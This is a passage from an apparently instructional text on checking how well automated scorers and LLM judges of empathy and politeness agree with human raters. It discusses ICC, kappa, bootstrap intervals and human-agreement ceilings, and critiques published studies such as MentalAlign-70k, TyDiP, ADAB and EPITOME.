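Consistency is therefore 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90, and absolute agreement is 1.8 / (2.0 + 0.6) = 0.69. The extra 0.6 in the denominator is the penalty for leniency. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because consistency well above absolute agreement is a sign of systematic bias between raters. Consistency is slightly lower than Pearson's r here (0.90 against 0.94) because the scorer's ratings cover a narrower range than people's, and differences in spread don't affect r.

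### What the example scorer is fit for

If five replies were a large enough sample, this scorer would be a reasonable tool for ranking. It could sort replies roughly from worst to best, or compare two chatbots if it overrated both by the same amount.

The scorer would be a bad tool for enforcing a threshold. If a company held back every reply rated below 4, it would hold back A, B and C based on the human ratings, but only A based on the scorer's. Subtracting one point from each of the scorer's ratings mostly fixes this. Four of the five ratings then match exactly, kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.72, and weighted kappa rises to 0.88. The developer would have to confirm the correction on new replies, since any correction looks good on the replies used to choose it.

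People think E is better than D, but the scorer gives both the same mark, so neither subtraction nor any other adjustment to the scores can separate them. If the score were used as a training reward, a model that already wrote replies like D would earn no extra reward for writing replies like E.

### How many texts are enough

A bootstrap interval is the usual way to express the uncertainty in these figures. An analyst draws a random sample of five replies from the original five, allowing repeats, recalculates the statistic, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For leniency in the example, it runs from 0.4 to 1.0. About a third of the samples don't include E, and in those leniency is exactly 1.

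Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. If a scorer's correlation with people is 0.5, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 texts, 0.34 to 0.63 with 100, and 0.42 to 0.57 with 400. Thirty texts are too few to distinguish a nearly useless scorer from a good one. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that about 100 texts were often enough to decide whether a model can stand in for one of several human raters. Studying rare failures takes many more texts, since a random 100 of Suh and colleagues' conversations would contain only about three that users had rated poor or very poor.

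The interval also depends on what the developer resamples. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, resampled its test items 5,000 times. Its intervals describe how the result might change with other items, but not with other raters. If ten chatbots answer the same post, their replies share whatever makes that post hard to judge, so it is better to resample whole posts than individual replies. If the developer claims that a scorer can rank chatbots it wasn't tested on, the chatbots are the sample, and there are usually very few of them.

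### MentalAlign-70k

The intervals for MentalAlign-70k, a set of ratings of replies to people seeking mental health support, are wide because it includes so few systems. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 one-turn conversations in English, each with a person's message and a counsellor's original reply, although ChatGPT had reworded some of this material. They added replies from nine language models, making ten per conversation. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing who or what had written them, for a total of 70,000 ratings.

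Four language-model judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then rated the same replies with the same rubric. Newer judges have since replaced all four. For each judge, the team left out one model from the same company, in case the judge scored that model too highly. The table gives the range across the four judges for three of the attributes.

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Leniency (points) | Pearson's r on single replies |
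|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.36 to 0.52 |

The pattern in the five-reply example is stronger for empathy. The judges largely agreed with the experts about which systems were more empathetic, but rated them all much too high. GPT-4o was the most lenient, with an average of 4.78 against the experts' 3.96. On guidance, which means offering clear next steps, the judges were usually less lenient, so their scores were closer to the experts'.

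Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration, such as subtracting a judge's leniency, can correct a steady bias like this. For empathy, it would correct the average but not the crowding at the top of the scale. The experts' ratings of single replies had a standard deviation of about 0.98, while the judges' standard deviations ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The paper prints every rating for one conversation, in which a person describes negative thoughts, worries and feeling self-conscious about their weight. The experts gave seven of the ten replies a 3 for empathy, two a 4 and one a 5. GPT-4o gave the original reply a 4 and all nine model replies a 5. Subtracting 0.8 from GPT-4o's scores would leave those nine replies tied.

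#### Ranking systems and judging single replies

The consistency figures describe how well the judges rank systems. Before calculating the ICCs, Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's ratings over all the conversations. If a judge rates one reply too high and the next too low, the two errors largely cancel out in the average, but the score for each reply a user receives is still wrong.

The last column of the table gives the correlation between the judges' and experts' ratings of single replies. The paper doesn't report these correlations, but they can be calculated from its averages, standard deviations and squared errors. For empathy they are only about 0.5, which means a judge's ratings account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the experts' ratings. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing chatbots but unreliable for deciding whether a particular reply was cold. *An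 LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for other traits. On 300 single samples of model behaviour, the correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and agreement improved substantially once the team averaged the samples for each model.

#### Why the intervals are wide

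After averaging, each ICC is computed from only nine numbers per rater. For empathy, the 95% interval for consistency runs from 0.33 to 0.89 for GPT-4o and from 0.43 to 0.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the usual labels, that is a range from poor to excellent. Another thousand conversations would barely narrow these intervals, because the bootstrap resamples systems, not conversations.

The paper refers to nine models, but its averages make sense only if the nine are eight models and the original counsellors' replies. The counsellors' replies have an average empathy rating of about 2.8, while the models' averages range from 3.6 to 4.6. This gap means that the counsellors' replies alone account for about two-thirds of the variation in the experts' empathy averages. A judge can therefore achieve high consistency largely by rating the counsellors' replies as less warm than the models', which is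 much easier than ranking eight fluent chatbots. The counsellors' replies are absent from about a third of the bootstrap draws, which probably explains much of the interval's width.

Safety has the opposite problem, because the systems hardly differ. The experts' averages run from about 4.4 to 5.0 for safety, compared with 2.1 to 4.5 for guidance. An ICC measures differences between systems relative to the leftover disagreement, so it falls when the systems are alike, even if the judges make no larger errors. That happened here, since with all four judges the leftover disagreement (MSE) was smaller for safety than for guidance. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges may lack the expertise to rate safety, but the figures don't establish this, and on single replies GPT-4o tracked the experts about as well on safety (0.52) as on empathy (0.50). However, we can't tell from this dataset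 how well a judge would recognise an unsafe reply, because it contains few of them.

The paper labels each result's reliability as good, moderate or poor based on the width of the interval, with cut-offs taken from the spread of widths in the same study. GPT-4o's guidance ratings therefore count as "good" even though they were 0.77 points too high on average. The separate figures are more useful than the labels.

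### The human ceiling

MentalAlign-70k does not report how well its three experts agreed with one another, which makes its other figures harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.5 between the scorer and the experts on single replies would be disappointing if the experts correlated at 0.9 with one another, but close to the best possible if they correlated at 0.5. The experts may not have rated the same replies. Badawi and colleagues put the total effort at 80 to 170 hours, at 5 to 10 minutes per conversation, which is about enough time for one person to read each conversation once.

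A scorer can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with one another, so human agreement serves as a ceiling. Kumar and colleagues argue that expert agreement is a more informative benchmark for a judge than classification scores such as F1. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 and with the model judge at 0.71, so the judge had little room to improve. The ceiling can be much higher, as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where the nine raters correlated at 0.97 on average. Noisy human ratings wouldn't explain why a judge fell well short of that.

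#### Unfair comparisons with the ceiling

A scorer compared with the experts' average has an advantage over individual experts compared with each other, as with the Endorse ratings in Chi and colleagues' study. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts was substantially higher than the typical correlation between two experts, and concludes that the judge matches expert opinion more consistently than one expert matches another. A 17th expert would have had the same advantage. If any two raters correlate at 0.4, one more rater of the same quality should correlate at about 0.6 with the average of 16 others.

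Noisy human ratings can inflate a scorer's apparent quality in another way. Elangovan and colleagues studied a task where five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Over all the items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the label from the model Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model appeared to have reached the limit set by human agreement. The team then divided the items by how much the people had agreed.

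| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| People unanimous (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 80% of people agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model appeared to match people only because of the items on which people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate this with a scorer that answers at random. When two people give different labels, a third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, so even random labels look competitive. The 1.00 in the second row is true by definition, because the team selected items on which everyone agreed. The model's 0.83 is more informative, since it means that the model missed some answers on which all five people agreed. People usually disagree more about empathy than they did on this task, so the same check is worth making there. A developer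 can start with the replies that nearly everyone found warm or nearly everyone found cold, and see whether the scorer gets those right.

A fairer test compares the scorer and a person on the same task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) checks, for each human rater, whether the model matches the rest of the group better than that person does. If the model does better than at least half of the raters, the test supports using it instead of a human rater. This requires the same people to rate every text, which isn't the case in large datasets such as POPQUORN. *AltRA-Test* avoids this requirement by drawing a few human ratings for each text, replacing one with the model's rating, and checking that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a set margin. A model that passes either test is about as good as another rater from the same group, which is a low standard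 if the raters barely agree with each other.

Agreement between model judges can't serve as a ceiling, because the judges may share the same mistakes. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics without using human labels made five judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

### What a median correlation leaves out

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language-model judges on healthcare tasks. Across 13 of those studies, correlations between the judges and human experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

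The median covers very different tasks. GPT-4 reached 0.92 in scoring clinical skills, which is near the top of the range. Results for open-ended counselling are near the bottom. GPT-4o, for example, reached only 0.48 when it rated the safety of counselling replies. These lower results are probably a better guide than the median for scoring empathy in emotional support. Li and colleagues avoid pooling the results into one estimate because the studies differ too much in their tasks, rubrics and reference ratings.

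Agreement also depends on which human judgements the scorer is compared with. In one of the reviewed studies, an automated judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Small changes to the material can affect agreement too. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

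A correlation also doesn't show whether a scorer is too lenient. The scorer in the five-reply example has a correlation of 0.94, which would put it at the top of the review's range, but it would still let through two of the three replies that people wanted to hold back.

Ten of the 13 correlations are Pearson's and three are Spearman's, but this matters less than whether a study correlated scores for single texts or averages. In MentalAlign-70k, GPT-4o's empathy ratings correlate with human ratings at about 0.5 on single replies and 0.84 on averages for whole systems. The same ratings could therefore fall well below or well above the review's median, depending on which correlation is used.

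## Testing politeness scorers

Much of the evidence about politeness scorers comes from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a set of requests rated for politeness that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues published in 2013. Researchers still train and test scorers on it, so how it measures politeness affects their results.

### From slider to score

Five raters scored each request. Each rater read 13 requests at a time and rated each one on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". Because some raters are stricter than others, the team converted every rating to a z-score by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose the slider runs from 0 to 100 and two raters both put a request at 55. The z-score is +1.5 for a strict rater who averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, but −1.5 for a generous rater who averages 70 with the same standard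 deviation. A request's politeness score is the average of its five z-scores.

This removes differences in leniency, but also the absolute level of politeness. A score of 0 means only that a request is as polite as the average one in the collection, and that average might be courteous or brusque. A scorer trained on these numbers can learn to rank requests, but not to tell whether one is polite enough.

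The scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 1 if the five raters always agreed and about 0.45 if they rated at random. This implies that any two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.36, so a single person's rating is a poor guide to the average.

### What each marker adds

The team looked for markers in the Wikipedia requests only and kept the Stack Exchange requests for testing. The table lists some of the markers, the average score of the requests containing each one, and the share of those requests that ranked in the most polite quarter. A marker unrelated to politeness would have an average of 0 and a share of 25%.

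| Marker | Example | Average score | In the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | 70% |
| Indirect opening | "By the way, where did you find" | 0.63 | 58% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Greeting | "Hey, I just tried to" | 0.43 | 45% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
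| "Can" or "will" | "Can you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 | 15% |
| Claim of fact | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

Requests with "could you" or "would you" score well above average for politeness, while those with "can you" or "will you" score close to average. This fits Brown and Levinson's theory, since "could" makes a request easier to refuse. The theory also counts hedges as polite, but they hardly raise a request's chance of reaching the top quarter. Thanks is the strongest marker, though 22% of the requests that contained it fell outside the top quarter.

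The team combined the markers with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. It learns a weight for each feature, adds up the weights of the features present in a request, and labels the request polite if the total passes a threshold. The features were the 20 markers and every word that appeared at least 10 times. "Could you" and "please" often occur in the same request, so the average politeness score for each includes some of the other's effect. Fitting all the weights together accounts for this overlap.

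### The claim of near-human accuracy

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained and tested the classifier within each site, then trained it on one site and tested it on the other. To measure human accuracy, they collected three new ratings of each request and checked whether the average fell on the correct side of zero. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Wikipedia only | Stack Exchange only | Wikipedia to Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange to Wikipedia |
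|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 79.8% | 74.5% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Words and markers | 83.8% | 78.2% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| People | 86.7% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

Within a site, the classifier scored within three points of people, and the paper describes its performance as close to human. But the test used only the most and least polite quarters of the requests, leaving out the middle half.

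The team left out the middle half of the requests because people rarely agree about them. In the least polite quarter of the Wikipedia requests, all five raters moved the slider to the same side for 62% of requests, and in the most polite quarter for 51%. In the two middle quarters, the figures were only 8% and 3%. Part of this difference is automatic, since a request that all five raters find polite will usually have a high enough average to land in the top quarter. Still, it is hard to say which label is correct when raters disagree about a request.

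The near-human claim therefore applies to telling clearly polite requests from clearly less polite ones. People would also do worse on the middle half of requests, so we can't tell from this test whether the gap between people and the scorer would widen or shrink there. Many uses depend on small differences in politeness. A company checking whether a rewrite made an email slightly more polite needs a scorer that can distinguish a 0.1 from a 0.4, and so does a developer who uses the score as a training reward.

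For anyone who wants to score their own texts, results from testing a classifier on a different site from the one it was trained on are a better guide. On requests from Stack Exchange, the classifier trained on Wikipedia was 13 percentage points less accurate than people.

The team nevertheless ran the classifier on all 400,000 requests, including the middling ones, and used its estimated probability of "polite" as a graded score. They checked their main comparisons against human ratings and found the same patterns. For example, people who ask questions on Stack Exchange were more polite than those who answer on both measures. This supports using such a scorer to compare large groups.

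### A polite request, a sarcastic one and a curt one

Suppose one Wikipedia editor writes to another, "Nice work so far on your rewrite. Could you please say more about the sources?" The request contains three markers of politeness, shown here with their average scores: deference (0.78), "could you" (0.47) and "please" in the middle of a sentence (0.49). Most readers would agree that the request is polite. Adding the averages gives 1.74, which overstates the effect because the markers overlap, but the request would probably still rank near the top.

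Now suppose the message is "Thank you so much for deleting my section. Could you please tell me what you were thinking?" The markers are gratitude (0.87), "could you" and "please", which add up to 1.83, so the sarcastic message scores as more polite than the sincere one. Word counts help a little if "deleting" tends to occur in rude requests. But the classifier adds the same amount for "thank you" whatever comes after it, so it can't learn that thanking someone for doing harm is an insult.

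Scorers can fail on curt messages in a different way. The message "I read your draft. Did anyone check it before you posted it?" implies a criticism without using any of the list's rude markers. It opens with "I" (0.12) and contains "you" (0.05), so a marker count would rate it slightly more polite than average.

*Keeping Up Appearances* (2020) argues that this is a general problem with reducing politeness to a rating or one of two labels. Models trained that way mostly learn the overt markers and miss the indirect ways people protect or attack each other's face. A more flexible model, the neural network in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), learned much the same markers without being given them: gratitude, greetings, deference, positive words and "could you". This confirms that the markers on the 2013 list matter to raters, but a model can do well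 on the corpus by relying on them.

### Moving to a new site

Newer models are more accurate, but they also lose accuracy on a new site. In *Speech Act Patterns for Improving Generalizability of Explainable Politeness Detection Models*, Aljanaideh (2025) trained several classifiers on the Wikipedia requests and tested them on both sites, again using only the top and bottom quarters. Aljanaideh aimed to improve classifiers whose features a person can inspect.

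Word-based features generalise poorly across sites because each site has its own vocabulary. Aljanaideh therefore had GPT-4 mark the words, phrases and sentences that perform one of ten speech acts, such as thanking, apologising or hedging. An algorithm then grouped similar examples of each act, taking into account the surrounding text and whether the requests were polite. "I am sorry" and "apologies" can be in the same group even though they share no words.

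The groups also separate different uses of the same device. In one group of hedges, which includes "If you have time" after a friendly greeting, 89% of the requests were polite. In another, which includes "But if you just got the idea today", only 42% were. The 2013 list would treat both as the same marker.

| Features | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013 markers alone | 78.8% | 60.3% |
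| The 2013 markers and single words | 82.2% | 67.2% |
| Speech-act groups alone | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| Speech-act groups, word groups and single words | 82.7% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 89.1% | 75.5% |

The speech-act groups were no better than the old markers when used alone. Combined with word features, they gave the best result on Stack Exchange of any classifier a person can inspect, about four points above the best earlier combination. In a manual check of 100 of GPT-4's labels, 83 were right.

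BERT, a language model from 2018 that Aljanaideh trained further on the same requests, was the most accurate on both sites. Its 89.1% on Wikipedia is higher than the human figure from 2013, although the two tests did not use exactly the same requests. On Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell by almost 14 points, to about five points below human accuracy, even though both sites consist of written English from online communities and US raters labelled both. A developer who applies the classifier to customer-service chats should expect at least as large a drop until a test shows otherwise.

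### Nine more languages

One of the first large tests across languages found that a politeness classifier trained on English performed fairly well on other languages. For *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected 500 requests in each of nine languages from Wikipedia discussion pages. They used original text rather than translations, which can lose politeness. Three people who spoke both the language and English rated each request from −3 to +3.

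Srinivasan and Choi then trained a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 1,926 English requests from the Stanford corpus and tested it on each language without further training. The test again covered only the top and bottom quarters, which left 250 requests per language. The table gives the model's accuracy and the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Language | Correlation between raters | Model's accuracy |
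|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.39 | 86.8% |
| Afrikaans | 0.37 | 85.6% |
| Vietnamese | 0.41 | 84.4% |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 84.0% |
| French | 0.53 | 82.0% |
| Hungarian | 0.52 | 81.2% |
| Korean | 0.60 | 78.4% |
| Tamil | 0.33 | 78.0% |
| Russian | 0.51 | 66.8% |

The model reached 89.2% accuracy on English requests. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain why it did worse in some languages. Korean raters agreed with one another most closely, yet the model's accuracy in Korean was among the lowest, and Russian raters agreed much more closely than Hindi raters did. The model probably missed cues that native speakers recognise.

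Srinivasan and Choi estimate that human accuracy is around 90%, at least 10 points above the model's in six of the nine languages. To get this figure, they compared one rater's label with the average of the other two. But they had already used all three ratings to decide which requests counted as extreme. A request rarely gets into the top quarter if one of its three raters rated it low, so the raters tend to agree on the remaining requests, and the true gap is probably smaller.

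The team also translated 15 of the 20 English markers, using software that matches words across languages. "Please" was associated with higher politeness in every language except Spanish. Most other markers also had similar effects across languages, though some of the exceptions could be due to translation errors.

Formality was a poor substitute for politeness. The politeness classifier gave informal English sentences and their formal rewrites the same label in 81% of cases, though it rated the formal version as at least slightly more polite in 68%. Readers also differ, with women rating formally worded emails as more polite than men do, according to *Gender and Politeness Perception* (Aljanaideh, 2026).

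### A Hindi classifier and its human benchmark

A classifier can also learn from labelled examples in the language it will score. Kumar (2021), in *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts*, trained one on about 26,000 blog comments that two annotators had sorted into four classes: neutral, appropriate, polite and impolite. "Appropriate" covers courtesy that people notice only when it is missing. Hindi speakers are expected to use the respectful form of "you" to an older person, for example, and leaving it out can be rude. A scorer that only adds points for the markers it finds cannot detect a missing one.

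The classifier was right on 75.5% of the test comments when it used single words as features. Adding pairs of words and a list of polite Hindi constructions, such as honorific verb forms and softening particles, raised this to 77.6%. Kumar gives human accuracy as 79% and concludes that the classifier is within two percentage points of it.

The human figure is weaker than it looks because it measures how often the two annotators agreed on a trial set of 150 comments, which they had already labelled once. On their first attempt, they agreed on only 50%. Kumar attributed this to unclear categories, gave them a more detailed manual and had them revise their labels, after which they agreed on about 80%. With so few comments, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 73% to 86%, so a two-point gap means little. The result does show that a fairly simple classifier can reproduce most of the labels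 across all four classes, including the neutral texts that the English tests left out.

### Arabic, with the neutral texts left in

*ADAB* (Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic benchmark, also keeps the neutral texts. It contains 10,000 texts from YouTube comments, tweets, product reviews and app reviews. Two annotators with doctorates in Arabic linguistics labelled them polite, neutral or impolite. On a sample of 2,000 texts, their agreement was 0.703 on Cohen's kappa.

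About 71% of the texts are neutral, 19% polite and 10% impolite, so accuracy mostly reflects how well a scorer does on the neutral ones. Macro-F1 is a better measure. For each class, F1 combines the share of the scorer's labels that are correct with the share of that class's texts that it identifies. Macro-F1 averages the three F1 scores, so the impolite class counts as much as the neutral one.

The best of the 40 set-ups was MARBERT, a model that had learned from Arabic social media before the team trained it on the labelled texts. It reached 91% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.86. The best classifier using word frequencies and the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three worked examples in its prompt, both had a macro-F1 of 0.71.

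With one example or none, the same model scored 74.85% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.285. A scorer that labelled every text neutral would get exactly these figures if 74.85% of the test texts were neutral, because its F1 would be 0.856 for the neutral class and 0 for the other two, which averages to 0.285. Either the model answered "neutral" every time or something went wrong in recording its answers. Al-Khalifa and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 0.56 for language models and 0.79 for models like MARBERT, but the language models' average includes these runs. They also did little to improve their prompts. The comparison shows that a model trained on the task did very well, but not how well a carefully prompted judge would do.

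MARBERT's mistakes resemble the English ones. It labelled an insult neutral when it came with "Subhan'Allah" ("Glory be to God"), a phrase that can express wonder or exasperation. It also labelled "I wouldn't watch the episode even if you gave me a million dollars" neutral, which is rude only if you understand the exaggeration, and it missed idioms from regional dialects.

### Language models as judges of politeness

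Few studies so far seem to have directly compared language-model judges with people on politeness, and they measure different things. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models rated workplace emails as less polite on average than people did. Other work has looked at which cues the models use. For *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a model's assessments of explanations for why a text was polite. They mostly agreed with it on "please" and "thank you", but found that it gave too much credit to hedges and to wording such as "could you", and that it counted "we" as a sign of solidarity even when the word referred to an institution. *Is That Polite?*, a thesis on Mandarin, found that language models relied on surface features such as exclamation marks and showed little grasp of hedging and indirectness.

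The most detailed validation comes from *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing Werewolf, a game in which players talk and vote to find the hidden werewolves. The researchers tested whether polite wording made the players trust one another more. They needed a judge to identify which of Brown and Levinson's four strategies a remark used: bald on-record, positive politeness, negative politeness or off-record. This differs from rating how polite a remark is, since a blunt remark can be acceptable in a game.

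#### The test on the team's own rewrites

Li and colleagues took 13 remarks from earlier games and had a model rewrite each one in all four strategies, giving 52 items. Three of the bald rewrites failed a check on their meaning, so the team used the original remarks instead. Two members of the team labelled the items without knowing the intended strategy. The judge, GPT Luna 5.6, labelled each item three times, and the team kept the majority label. The team instructed the judge to identify what the remark was doing before deciding how it was doing it, and not to rely on markers alone.

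The judge matched the human label on 91% of the 43 items on which the two researchers agreed, with a kappa of 0.88. On all 52 items, it matched one researcher on 42 and the other on 43, or about 82%. The researchers matched each other on 43, so the judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result, but less impressive than 91% agreement would be on the full set.

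The items were also fairly easy, because the rewriting model had followed textbook definitions of the strategies. Off-record remarks were still the hardest. The judge recognised 6 of the 9 that both researchers had labelled off-record, compared with 33 of the 34 others.

#### The test on outside data

Li and colleagues then tested the judge on 135 items from Zhao and Hawkins, who had collected feedback on performances such as a presentation or a poem. Accuracy fell to 70% and kappa to 0.59.

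| Published label | Items | Judge gave the same label | Judge said "bald on-record" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Positive politeness | 45 | 32 | 11 |
| Negative politeness | 45 | 31 | 10 |
| Off-record | 14 | 1 | 11 |

The judge detected only 1 of the 14 off-record remarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the labellers having information the judge lacked. In Zhao and Hawkins' scenarios, each speaker privately rates the performance from 0 to 3 hearts, and the labellers could see this rating. If a speaker says "It was interesting" but privately gives 0 hearts, the remark is an understatement that hides a bad verdict, so labelling it "off-record" makes sense. The judge was given only the words, which could be an honest opinion. Most of the off-record items were plain verdicts such as "It was not good", so the data can't show whether the judge can detect a hint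 that is in the text.

This explanation is convincing for the off-record remarks, but they account for only 13 of the judge's 40 errors. Without them, accuracy would still be 78%. Most of the remaining errors were positive or negative politeness that the judge labelled bald. The two studies may separate these categories differently. Zhao and Hawkins' scheme counts enthusiastic words such as "wonderful" as positive politeness, while a judge that must not rely on markers could read "That was wonderful" as a direct statement.

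GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested the published labels, and Zhao and Hawkins checked every one and corrected those they thought wrong. They acknowledge that other researchers could have labelled many cases differently.

The errors would distort any count based on the judge. It labelled 47% of the items bald on-record, about twice the published share of 23%. When Li and colleagues used the judge on 1,429 remarks from actual games, it labelled 88% bald and 3% off-record. They treat the off-record figure as a lower bound. The labels for the other strategies are also uncertain, because the judge's three attempts did not all give the same label for 81 of the 178 remarks that it did not label bald, and nobody checked those labels by hand.

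Whether the judge should know the speaker's private opinion depends on what the score is for. A researcher studying how speakers hide bad news needs labels that take the hidden opinion into account, and should give it to the judge too. If the aim is to find out how a message comes across, the labels should come from people who know only what the recipient would know. Someone who has just given a terrible presentation and seen the audience's faces may understand "It was interesting" very well, so the judge may also need a description of the situation.

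## Testing empathy metrics and trained classifiers

Like politeness scorers, empathy scorers are too sensitive to surface wording. Their datasets also label different things. Some labels describe what a reply expresses, others describe what its writer felt, and some metrics use no empathy labels at all. Two scorers can therefore each do well on their own data but give the same chatbot conflicting scores.

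### EPITOME's classifier on therapy chatbots

Sharma and colleagues' 2020 classifier for EPITOME scores emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations from 0 to 2, and researchers were still using it in 2025. It is based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. About 70% of its training examples came from TalkLife and the rest from Reddit.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier's performance because many replies score 0. A program that always gave a score of 0 for interpretation would be right on about 78% of the TalkLife replies.

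A harder test is whether the classifier agrees with the people who receive the replies. Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, analysed ratings from 28 family caregivers in the United States. Each caregiver talked to four chatbots that deliver problem-solving therapy, a structured treatment that breaks a difficulty into manageable steps. After at least eight turns with a chatbot, the caregiver rated it from 0 to 2 on each of EPITOME's three dimensions. The team also ran the EPITOME classifier on the chatbots' replies in the same conversations.

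| Chatbot | Exploration, users | Exploration, classifier | Interpretation, users | Interpretation, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4o) | 1.54 | 1.02 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| 2 (GPT-4o) | 1.46 | 1.07 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| 4 (Llama 3) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.89 | 0.01 |

On exploration, users rated chatbot 4 highest and chatbots 2 and 3 joint lowest, while the classifier ranked chatbot 3 highest and chatbot 4 lowest.

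The differences between the chatbots in users' ratings were not statistically significant, so the order of those ratings may be due to chance. The differences in classifier scores were significant, including the gap between chatbots 3 and 4. The study therefore shows that chatbots can differ clearly in classifier scores without users noticing a matching difference, though it doesn't prove that the classifier ranked them wrongly.

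This is probably partly because the classifier and the users rated different things. The classifier's exploration scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, have an average and a standard deviation of about 1, which is possible only if nearly every reply got a 0 or a 2. The classifier in effect measured how often a reply contained a strong exploring question, which was about 62% of replies for chatbot 3 and 37% for chatbot 4. Users rated how far the chatbot had helped them explore feelings they hadn't expressed. One of them praised chatbot 4 for thoughtful questions and for reframing things in a new way. A few good questions can be enough to help users in this way, and they can feel interrogated if every reply contains one.

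The classifier's interpretation scores showed almost no understanding in any chatbot's replies, although users gave all four between 1.68 and 1.89 out of 2. One user felt understood when chatbot 4 remarked on how caregiving and personal life become intertwined, which fits EPITOME's definition of an interpretation. Either the classifier can't recognise understanding as these chatbots express it, or something went wrong when the team ran it. Wang and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained on single posts and replies, not longer conversations. The chatbots' turns were also long, averaging between 67 and 133 words.

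The published totals obscure some of this because the classifier's "total" for each chatbot repeats its score for emotional reactions. Adding the classifier's scores for all three dimensions puts chatbot 3 first and chatbot 4 last, whereas the users' totals put chatbot 4 first. The classifier and the users both rated chatbot 2 the warmest, so its scores for emotional reactions may carry over to new material better than those for the other two dimensions, though one study with four chatbots is weak evidence.

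### What writers say they felt

Many other classifiers were trained on data from the WASSA shared tasks, competitions on predicting empathy that ran from 2021 to 2024 at a workshop on computational sentiment analysis. Teams built models for the same dataset, and an organiser compared the results. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known of these datasets in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*. Participants read a news story about harm to people or to nature and wrote a short essay about their reaction. They then rated from 1 to 7 how sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and soft-hearted they felt. The average of the six ratings is the essay's empathy label, which models have to predict from the essay.

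The label therefore describes the writer's state of mind, which a reader can only guess at. Someone can be deeply moved by a story and write a dry summary of it, or write what they think a decent person should say without being moved. EPITOME's labels describe the words, so two trained readers can compare their judgements of the same text. The essays also aren't addressed to anyone, and nobody who suffered the harm reads them, so the labels don't measure whether anyone felt understood.

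When a developer uses a classifier trained on these labels to score a chatbot, the score predicts how much empathy a person would have reported after writing the same words. That may correlate with how empathetic the reply seems to a user, but the WASSA data can't show whether it does.

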